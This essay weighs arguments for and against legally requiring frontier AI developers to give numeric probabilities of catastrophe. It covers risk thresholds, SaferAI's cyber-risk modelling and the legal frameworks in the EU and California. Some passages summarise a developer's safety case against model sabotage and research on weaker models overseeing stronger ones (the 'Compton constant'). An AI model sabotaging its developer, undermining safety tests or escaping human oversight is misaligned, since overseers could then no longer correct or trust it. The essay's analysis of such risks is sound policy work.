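# Objections to Requiring AI Developers to Estimate the Probability of Catastrophe

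## What a required risk estimate is, and who has asked for one

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test their models for dangerous abilities and publish documents on how they manage the danger. Some researchers and campaigners want them to also estimate how likely these systems are to cause a catastrophe. Critics answer that no sound method exists for producing such a number, that officials would rely on it too heavily or be reassured by it, and that companies would skew it in their own favour. Both sides draw on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long set numeric limits on accidents. Much of the writing is about risk estimates in general, which doesn't automatically settle the narrower question of whether the law should require developers to produce them.

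### The parts of an estimate

A numeric risk estimate is a stated probability, or a yearly frequency, of harm above a stated severity over a stated period. "A 10 percent chance that AI goes badly" doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't specify what counts as "badly" or by when. An estimator has to specify four things before one company's figure can be compared with another's.

The first is the harm, including how it comes about. A terrorist group making a pathogen with a chatbot's help and a developer losing control of a model have different causes, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

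Definitions of catastrophic risk also differ in severity. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The February *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An event that meets California's definition should be a good deal more likely than one that meets Anthropic's. If two companies each used a different definition, a reader who saw only their estimates might conclude that one company was more reckless than the other.

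The period an estimate covers matters just as much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects risk limits from other industries, each set per unit of exposure. In US aviation, the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. Risk could be estimated per calendar year, per model release, or over a model's whole time in service, but these give different numbers.

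Last, the estimate may cover the total risk or only the marginal risk, meaning the risk one system adds to what would exist without it. Marginal risk depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Anthropic measures its marginal risk against the systems that other AI developers already offer. It also assesses what it calls absolute risk, which is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

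### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with invented figures, and every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that five groups in the world want to carry out a biological attack that would kill more than 50 people. Each makes 0.1 attempts a year, or one a decade, and an attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. Then

5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.01 attacks a year,

or one a century. Now a new AI model helps attackers through the steps where they used to fail, and the chance of success rises to 5 percent:

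5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025 attacks a year,

or one every 40 years. The total risk is 0.025 a year and the marginal risk is 0.015. Multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to an accident is the simplest form of probabilistic risk assessment, the method that engineers use for reactors and spacecraft.

A frequency converts into a probability. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate *f*, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*fT*). Over ten years, that is about 9.5 percent without the model and 22 percent with it. A company could truthfully give different impressions of the risk from the same inputs by reporting "2.5 percent a year", "22 percent over a decade" or "one and a half extra attacks a century".

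The baseline problem arises here too. Suppose a rival's model, already on sale, had raised the chance of success to 5 percent before the new model came out. If the new model is no more capable, its marginal risk is zero, while the total risk stays at 0.025. If each company measured itself against the others in this way, a whole industry could in principle report marginal risks near zero while the total risk was two and a half times its old level.

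### Thresholds and safety cases

An estimate can be compared with a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity must stop or change. If the threshold in the example were 0.02 attacks a year, the company's estimate of 0.025 would exceed it, and the company would have to add safeguards and estimate again. If the safeguards lowered the attackers' chance of success to 3 percent, the residual risk, or the risk that remains, would be 0.015 attacks a year.

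A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards become compulsory, whatever the estimated probability of harm. One example would be the ability to guide a novice through producing a known pathogen. A company can test for that ability without estimating how many terrorist groups exist.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. The text let them define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies with thresholds had defined them by capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. Risk also depends on how many malicious users there are and how well society has prepared for them. Because Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable", they recommend that companies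 set risk thresholds and use them to help decide where the capability thresholds belong, but then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its writer breaks a top-level claim ("this model will not sabotage the company that runs it") into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The part on sabotage in Anthropic's February report roughly follows this structure. Anthropic argues that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests found none, that the model could not have undermined those tests, and that it has little ability to plan in ways nobody can see. Anthropic concludes from these claims that the risk is very low. A safety case may or may not include probabilities, and some critics of risk numbers would accept one instead.

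### Who has asked for numbers

The best-known demand came in May 2025 from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). "They have to calculate the percentage." He meant the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. The term comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper Tegmark wrote with three MIT students.

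The physicist Arthur Compton is supposed to have supported the first nuclear test, in 1945, only after an estimate that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. The story is a bit awkward as a precedent for careful estimates, because its truth is in doubt and sources disagree about the number. Engels and colleagues call it apocryphal and give the estimate as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 33,000. The Guardian, citing a 1959 interview with Compton, gives slightly less than one in three million, which is about ninety times lower.

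The paper doesn't give a measured value for the constant either. It describes games in which a weaker language model tries to keep a stronger one in check, and estimates how often such oversight would succeed. With the stronger model 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating scale, the estimated success rate ranged from 9.4 percent to 51.7 percent depending on the game. The paper suggests that the same method, in more realistic settings, would yield an estimate of the constant. Tegmark told The Guardian that his own calculation gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the failure rate in the game where oversight did worst, but the article doesn't show his calculation, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

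The Compton constant also lacks a period, one of the four parts of the definition, because it is the chance of failure in one instance of oversight. Engels and colleagues show how to account for time. If such instances recur at intervals of τ, and a single failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after a time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ), where *p* is the constant. At *p* = 10 percent, that chance drops below one half at the seventh instance. A company that reported only *p* would leave out how often it was running the risk.

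Tegmark demands that the companies estimate the risk themselves. He argues that a figure several companies had calculated and agreed on would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

A month earlier, three authors had made a more detailed demand in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. The series carries its authors' own views and not the institute's. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found no provision in any of them for putting probabilities on anything. They invite the companies "to quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them", partly because they expect the beliefs to look weak once written down. Collman and colleagues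 want estimates for every source of risk, including dangers nobody has thought of yet, and want each company to say how much residual risk it would accept. The figures needn't sit in the framework itself. It would be enough for the framework to set out a process that produces well-calibrated estimates, before and after safeguards, and for the company to keep them up to date. (Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.)

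### What a mandate would leave to its drafters

Neither demand is a draft law. A legislator who wanted to make one a legal duty would have to make several choices, and how strongly each objection to risk numbers applies would depend on those choices.

One choice is whether to require a point estimate, a range or a full probability distribution. In the worked example, nobody would know that attackers succeed exactly 5 percent of the time. If the evidence supported only a range of 3 to 10 percent, the estimate would run from 0.015 to 0.05 attacks a year. Complaints about false precision, stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows, apply mostly to point estimates, though a range may also be too narrow.

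Legislators would also have to decide whether developers should publish their estimates or file them confidentially with a regulator. Collman and colleagues want the estimates published because their proposal is meant to open them to outside criticism. But a useful estimate of the risk from biological weapons might describe which steps defeat most attackers, and there are good reasons to keep that information from the public. Confidential filing would prevent an estimate from falsely reassuring the public, though it could still mislead the regulator.

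The most consequential choice is probably how to link the estimate to a threshold, if at all. A company might only report its estimate, with no further consequence. Alternatively, the estimate could be one consideration among several, or a fixed limit could decide the matter. Koessler and colleagues distinguish these last two as thresholds that inform decisions and thresholds that determine them. Crossing a limit could lead to a ban, or it could only oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator with the power of veto, or to run deeper tests. Hard limits are difficult to apply when the estimate is a range. For example, 0.015 to 0.05 straddles a limit of 0.02, so the drafters would have to say which end counts.

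Risk estimates also differ in whether they give one total or rate each scenario separately. Tegmark's constant is a single number for one kind of disaster, whereas Collman and colleagues want a sum over all kinds. Anthropic's February report rates each of four scenarios separately. If two disasters can happen together, adding their probabilities overstates the chance that at least one occurs. The sum also omits any scenario not on the list, however likely it is. Separate figures avoid the first problem, but they don't tell readers how dangerous the company's work is overall, which is what most people would ask.

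### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's rules nor California's require a developer to state a numeric probability of catastrophe. In the EU, developers can comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, and the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow it. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, final since July 2025, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, but they may do so with a score such as "moderate" or a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely". (AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this step as one that "quantifies" both, but also lists the qualitative option.) Signatories judge whether risks are acceptable using tiers that they must define by model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates. They must also estimate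 when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but this is a forecast of capabilities rather than harm. They send their reports to the EU's AI Office. Under SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, large developers must publish a framework with their capability thresholds, along with summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law sets a numeric threshold for severity, at 50 people or $1 billion, but for probability it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

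A Californian developer that volunteered a probability estimate would take on some legal risk, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a group report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's general approach as letting companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. A bill in the US Congress would go further on disclosure. According to MIRI's sympathetic summary, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), developers would hand over data, model weights and architecture to an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy before deploying a system. The government would do the evaluation, and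 the summary does not mention developers providing a probability.

### Words in the developers' own reports

Anthropic's recent risk reports give their overall ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report rates the risk as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and for known types of chemical and biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the argument for the automated-research rating, so outsiders can examine verbal ratings as well as numeric ones.

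Anthropic says in a footnote that it prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50 percent or more in relative terms. Readers can't calculate a probability from that figure without knowing the likelihood before the increase.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell whether that step means the risk doubled or rose tenfold. The August report does give a formula for a numeric estimate, which multiplies, for each type of misalignment, the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Anthropic then argues for its rating of each factor in terms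 such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doesn't know how anyone would measure the factors.

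## The case for requiring numbers

Supporters of risk estimates often start from the fact that a company can't release a model without accepting some danger, as Koessler and colleagues point out. Collman and colleagues are harsher, accusing developers of quietly assuming that any risk missing from their safety frameworks is low enough to leave out. Supporters argue that if a company has to judge the risk anyway, legislators are only choosing whether outsiders can see that judgement.

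The argument is partly right, but a release reveals much less than a number.

### What a release implies

Suppose a company expects a benefit *B* from releasing a model, puts the harm of a catastrophe at *H* on the same scale, and thinks the release would cause the catastrophe with probability *p*. If it weighs expected benefit against expected harm, it releases only when

*p* × *H* ≤ *B*, which is the same as *p* ≤ *B*/*H*.

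If the benefit of a release is $1 billion and the harm from a catastrophe is $1 trillion, a company that goes ahead shows that it puts the probability of catastrophe at one in 1,000 or less. It needn't have decided whether the probability is one in 2,000 or one in a billion. Similarly, someone who won't pay $10 for a ticket that could win $1 million presumably thinks the chance of winning is below about one in 100,000, but may have no view on what the chance is.

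Outsiders can't work out the bound unless they know *B* and *H*, and the company's *H* may be far smaller than the public's. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, however many people die, so for the same $1 billion benefit it could rationally accept a probability of 1 percent. If the public puts the harm at $10 trillion, its limit is 0.01 percent. This supports requiring numbers, because a decision to release mixes the company's view of the probability with its view of how much a catastrophe matters, and the company has no special authority on the second. If the company had to state *p* separately, others could combine that estimate with their own *H*.

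A company's *p* could mean the total probability of catastrophe or the amount its release adds. The added risk is what matters for the company's own decision, and it may be zero. A company might believe that humanity faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it builds the most capable models, and 21 percent if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. It would then release with a clear conscience even though it believed the total risk was very high. Collman and colleagues grant in a footnote that developers may think they reduce risk on net. They criticize Anthropic because it had not published such a calculation, although one argument for founding the company was that its research would help the world understand AI risk.

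Koessler and colleagues list examples of decision rules that use no probability. Under a best-available-technology rule, a company must install the best safeguards that exist and may then go ahead, whatever risk remains. Under a consent rule, it may go ahead if the people exposed to the risk agree. Capability thresholds don't need a probability either.

A supporter can reply that requiring the best available safeguards is enough only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If those safeguards left a one-in-five chance of disaster, hardly anyone would think a company had done enough by installing them. People also cannot give informed consent to a risk of unknown size. This reply seems right, but it shifts the argument from the claim that companies already have a number in mind to the claim that they ought to have one. Whether they ought to depends on what the number would be useful for.

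The argument from release therefore supports, at most, a duty to state an upper bound. Collman and colleagues would often accept that. For example, Google DeepMind's tests might fail to flag a dangerous model, or its staff might wrongly think their safeguards sufficient. If the company considers these failures unlikely, Collman and colleagues want it to state a probability or an upper bound and explain how it reached that figure.

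### Numbers that others can dispute

One objection to publishing estimates is that people would simply call them wrong. Collman and colleagues answer that this "is, to some extent, the whole point". A critic can ask a company why it puts a danger below 1 percent, but has little to challenge in a framework that leaves the danger out, since the company has made no claim about it.

Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic recognized a potential risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because the capability was not yet well enough understood. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues think these two statements are inconsistent. They would accept setting persuasion aside because of a well-supported claim that its risk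 of catastrophe is below some percentage, but not because it is poorly understood.

They also object that this promise treats threats one at a time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company has left a hundred independent dangers unexamined, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. No single danger looks substantial, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. Developers who list the main foreseeable paths to harm and guard against each could miss this combined risk entirely, so Collman and colleagues insist on an estimate of total risk.

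A total has to cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and here they are relaxed about rough figures. They would accept a bare statement that the company sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from causes it hasn't foreseen. They argue that even an order-of-magnitude guess is useful, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for a different response from a 2 percent or 0.2 percent chance. On their view, an assessment with very wide uncertainty is still a good assessment if people understand the subject poorly. Besides the total and the residual risk they would accept, they want the companies to publish:

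- how reliable their safeguards are;
- how often their tests miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm, and what balance between the two they would accept;
- how they arrived at each number.

The explanation behind an estimate probably matters more than the number. A critic who hears only "2.5 percent a year" can disagree but can't say where the mistake is. Tegmark's 90 percent, published without its calculation, has this problem. If a company shows that it multiplied five groups by 0.1 attempts per group per year and a 5 percent chance of success, a terrorism specialist can argue that there are twenty such groups, which would quadruple the estimate. But outsiders can also examine reasoning that contains no numbers, as METR did for Anthropic. So letting outsiders challenge the reasoning is a strong argument for making companies show their work, and a somewhat weaker one for making them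 state a probability. A probability does let a critic who corrects one input see how much the conclusion has to change. Whether anyone would actually correct the numbers has to be judged from past cases.

Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate to be high enough to discourage investors and make policymakers ask whether the companies should exist. But their argument doesn't depend on that expectation, because a developer with good evidence that its models are safe would gain from disclosing its estimate.

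They address their demand to the companies rather than to legislators, but their own diagnosis leads fairly naturally to a legal duty. They believe that competition pushes developers to avoid honest assessments "in plausibly deniable ways", and if so, few developers will volunteer estimates. A duty to publish would not by itself remove that pressure, which would also affect any figures developers were legally required to produce. Perhaps for this reason, their fallback is more demanding than ordinary confidential filing. If the estimates can't be public, they want closed sessions with auditors and regulators who are skilled enough to spot weak reasoning and have the power to halt the research.

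### What numbers would be useful for

The more practical case comes from people who want to manage risks day to day. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has developed it furthest. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that estimates would let people compare AI risks with one another and with better-studied risks elsewhere. For example, they convert the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours into one in 114,155 aircraft-years. Comparison would also help a company decide how to spend its safety budget. In the earlier biological example, safeguards that cut the attackers' chance of success from 5 to 3 percent prevented 0.01 attacks a year. With a figure like that for each safeguard, the company could see which one prevents the most harm per dollar, which it can't do with ratings like "low"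 and "moderate".

SaferAI measures cyber risk in dollars and suggests casualties for chemical and biological risk, so comparing a ransomware wave with a pathogen still requires someone to put a price on a life. Specialists from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed this problem at the AI Action Summit. According to an OECD blog post, they warned that preferring quantities can hide how much a risk limit depends on value judgements.

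Numbers would also help people set limits in advance. OpenAI has defined one of its thresholds as the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. SaferAI complains in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that such wording is open to interpretation and that a company can easily reinterpret it when the threshold becomes inconvenient. Koessler and colleagues describe a numeric alternative, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much risk is too much. A company that wanted to exceed such a limit would have to change the limit or its risk estimate, and either change would be visible if the company had to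 publish both.

Some participants at the summit doubted that AI could have limits like those in aviation, because AI systems change constantly and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair response to the concern about novelty, but unlike reactors, frontier models don't have a single purpose or a known list of parts.

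Estimates built from several steps can show where people disagree. Suppose one expert puts the frequency of biological attacks at 0.025 a year and another at 0.25. If they compare their inputs, they may find that they agree about the number of groups and attempts, and differ only on whether attackers succeed 5 percent or 50 percent of the time. A laboratory would then know which experiment to run. If each expert had written "moderate risk", they might never have noticed that they disagreed. Murray and colleagues want evaluators to choose their next tests this way, by looking for the input whose uncertainty widens the final range the most.

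The last practical benefit is that a numeric prediction can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues contrast a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage, which is hard to refute, with a forecast of a tenfold increase. If damage stays flat from one year to the next, forecasters who predicted a tenfold increase know that something in their model is wrong.

This works well for ransomware, which is common, but badly for catastrophes. In the biological example, the chance of a decade with no attack is about 90 percent without the new AI model and 78 percent with it. Ten years without an attack would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.16, which is very weak evidence. A long record without catastrophes does rule out very high frequencies, as Murray and colleagues note for biological weapons, but most of that record predates capable AI. A regulator could still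 check some of the inputs, such as how often novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help.

### How SaferAI would produce a number

Most calls for risk estimates leave the method to the companies, but SaferAI has published a full six-step procedure and tested it on cyberattacks. It aims to follow the example of nuclear safety, where regulators began estimating the probability of reactor accidents in 1975.

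To choose scenarios, the analysts sort possible attacks by attacker, target and type. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states. The categories that Murray and colleagues use give 560 combinations. The analysts discard implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those that have happened before or that AI seems likely to make worse. SaferAI settled on nine scenarios after consulting four cybersecurity experts.

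**Breaking each scenario into factors.** The estimate for a scenario has the same form as the biological example, with damage added:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The analysts split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving between its machines. They include only steps whose failure would defeat the whole attack. If an attacker must complete every step, they multiply the probabilities. If there are alternative routes, they calculate the chance that at least one works. For example, if two independent ways into a network have a 30 and a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent.

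**Estimating the risk without AI.** Past incidents and statistics, mostly from before 2024, supply a baseline value for each factor, and an expert reviews it. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the supporting explanations. He objected to all three, which is mildly reassuring, although they tested only one person. The baseline will also get harder to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers increasingly use AI in ways that leave no record, so data on attacks without AI are running out.

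Ideally, each factor would have its own test of AI ability. SaferAI looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

**Expert elicitation** is a structured way of getting probability judgements from specialists. SaferAI asks experts how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step of an attack with a language model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers with experienced forecasters who probe their reasons, and finally answer again. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies.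 The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

To cover more scenarios, SaferAI has tried giving the same questions to a language model playing five different experts. On the scenario that humans had estimated, the model's probabilities were reasonably close to theirs, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were more conservative. SaferAI wants more validation before relying on this method.

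To combine the experts' answers, the analysts turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. A computer then draws a value for every factor, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times. A company could use the resulting spread of possible damages to state the chance that yearly losses exceed a given sum.

Even nine scenarios at $10,000 each would cost $90,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, so expense isn't a serious objection to a mandate. Finding experts may be harder, because a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the risk in question.

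The exercise produced some findings that a verbal rating would have missed. As AI ability increased, the experts' uncertainty rose along with the expected damage. Without AI, attackers had more trouble gaining higher permissions on a machine than moving from one machine to the next. With the best AI agents of late 2025, moving between machines became the harder step. A defender could use that to decide where to spend money, even if the estimate of total damage in dollars was badly wrong. Murray and colleagues say that much of the value comes from building the model, before anyone adds numbers to it, but this reversal appears only once the steps have probabilities.

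SaferAI acknowledges weaknesses in its method. The method gives no figure for total risk, because experts could only judge scenarios described in great detail, and that detail limited the range of scenarios covered. This is a large gap, because Collman and colleagues ask for total risk. Murray and colleagues also think they probably underestimate rare, extreme outcomes, and would model those separately. As of the published account, SaferAI hadn't yet checked its models against real incidents, and it assumed that defenders don't improve as AI does.

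They also treat most factors as independent, which can make an estimate too low. Suppose a type of attack is equally likely to draw 5 groups that each have a 2 percent chance of success or 15 groups that each have a 6 percent chance, because easier attacks attract more people. If each group makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.5. An analyst who averages each factor separately gets 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, which is a fifth too low. Modelling the links between factors would fix this, but the number of links grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs of factors in a five-factor model and forty-five in a ten-factor model, and each pair might need its own estimate.

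A critic commenting on SaferAI's account suggested showing cybersecurity experts the new AI model and asking them directly how much damage it will do each year. The experts could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as a surge of attacks once one type proves profitable, or governments stepping in. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, and cited older research in which breaking a question up improved the answers. The critic responded that if experts agree on every input but still disagree about the total, they disagree with the formula, and the procedure has only hidden that disagreement. This seems to be a good objection, at least to treating consensus on the inputs as confidence in the result. SaferAI's better reply is that a direct answer wouldn't show which steps the risk comes from. It hopes to run both methods and use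 the direct answers to correct the detailed ones, but hasn't yet done so.

The method is also most developed for the least dramatic risks. Murray and colleagues believed in 2025 that it could extend to biological weapons and to loss of control, the disaster that Tegmark's constant describes. SaferAI has since begun work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For loss of control, however, its staff wrote in the same exchange of comments that they were pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature". If legislators required companies to estimate the probability of loss of control today, they would be demanding a number that the strongest advocates of quantification aren't currently trying to produce.

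### Informing decisions without determining them

The people who know these methods best tend to want a limited role for the results. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates unreliable and conclude that they should inform decisions about AI but not determine them. SaferAI warns against using its own figures directly for decisions without further validation. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, would use the output of risk models as one kind of evidence in a safety case, which would provide the overall argument.

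This position is compatible with a legal duty to estimate. A regulator could require developers to produce a number, explain it and take it into account, without setting a figure at which they must stop. But the position counts against a law that sets a hard numeric limit on risk, at least for now. Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if estimates become more reliable, and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set them.

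If an estimate only has to "inform" a decision, a company can always say that it considered the estimate and went ahead for other reasons. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), an earlier paper led by Jackson, warns that quantification alone isn't enough and that thresholds matter only when they connect to decisions, such as halting development or restricting a release. Collman and colleagues say that a company whose estimate is high should either stop or state explicitly why it thinks continuing is worthwhile. This could serve as a middle course, because it would leave the decision with the company's leaders but make the number awkward for them to ignore.

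Koessler and colleagues don't appear to have withdrawn their advice since 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where they wrote the paper, still summarizes it with the recommendation to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Schuett, one of the co-authors, returned to the subject with a different group in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). They questioned 166 experts in 2024, and they too start from the position that it is unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. Companies still mainly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues, who want quantitative models, reported that specialists had reached no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

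## The objection that the numbers have no sound basis

Even the people who build quantitative models of AI risk say their field has no agreed method. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go much further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are guesses, that nobody can tell which guesses are better, and that governments shouldn't restrict AI development because of them. They were writing about long-range forecasts, usually from surveys or forecasting tournaments, not about a developer's estimate of the harm from one of its own models. How much of their argument applies to a developer's estimate depends heavily on which harm is being estimated.

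### Three ways to back up a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a probability is not credible on its own. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. They identify three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

Analysts usually estimate a probability by induction from a set of past cases, called a reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. No reference class is uniquely correct, but a different choice might change the insurer's estimate by 20 percent, which the insurer can tolerate. Political forecasters have to rely on looser comparisons. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species,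 the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps answer the main unknowns, which are whether superintelligent AI is possible and whether humans could lose control of it.

Deduction from a theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can extend the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to much larger ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an asteroid would have to be for the dust from its impact to ruin agriculture worldwide. No such theory exists for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need from the number of computations in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor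 find the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier than the asteroid ones, and the estimates don't bear on loss of control at all.

The remaining option is subjective probability, which is the forecaster's own judgement. They think calling an estimate subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where specialists and skilled forecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. The estimates still differed enormously, and the written reasons were mostly speculation. A better model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the forecaster must also estimate the probability that the model is wrong, which no model can supply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that takes the danger seriously, also concedes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

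### Are there really no precedents?

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) answers that an unprecedented catastrophe can be broken into steps that have precedents. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, divides human extinction into three steps: someone builds AI more capable than humans, the AI turns out not to share human goals, and it wipes out humanity. For the first step, a forecaster can look at the games and tests where machines already beat people. For the second, there are AI systems that misbehave, as well as employees and corporations that don't serve the people they are supposed to serve. For the third, there is the record of other species, which have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the three together.

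These precedents are relevant, but they mostly show that each step is possible, and multiplying the probabilities requires an estimate of how likely each step is. If the evidence only places each of the three probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, their product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 percent. The later probabilities must also be conditional on the earlier steps, so the forecaster has to estimate the chance of misalignment in an AI far more capable than any that has misbehaved so far. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components and reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts to estimate them.

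A different reply is that fuzzy reference classes are normal. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that nuclear escalation has hardly any precedents either, and people still have to think about it. She also describes how the site's community forecast a Russian invasion of Ukraine, putting the probability at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February. During those weeks, Foreign Policy published an article arguing that Russia probably wouldn't attack, and Al Jazeera published one that ruled out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports using numbers, though a single success can't establish a track record, and the question was settled within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics.

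Hickman argues that giving numbers also shows how people would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who estimates the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the sceptic might raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But these numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk today of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. The example partly supports Hickman, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". It also shows how easily numbers invented for an argument can be inconsistent.

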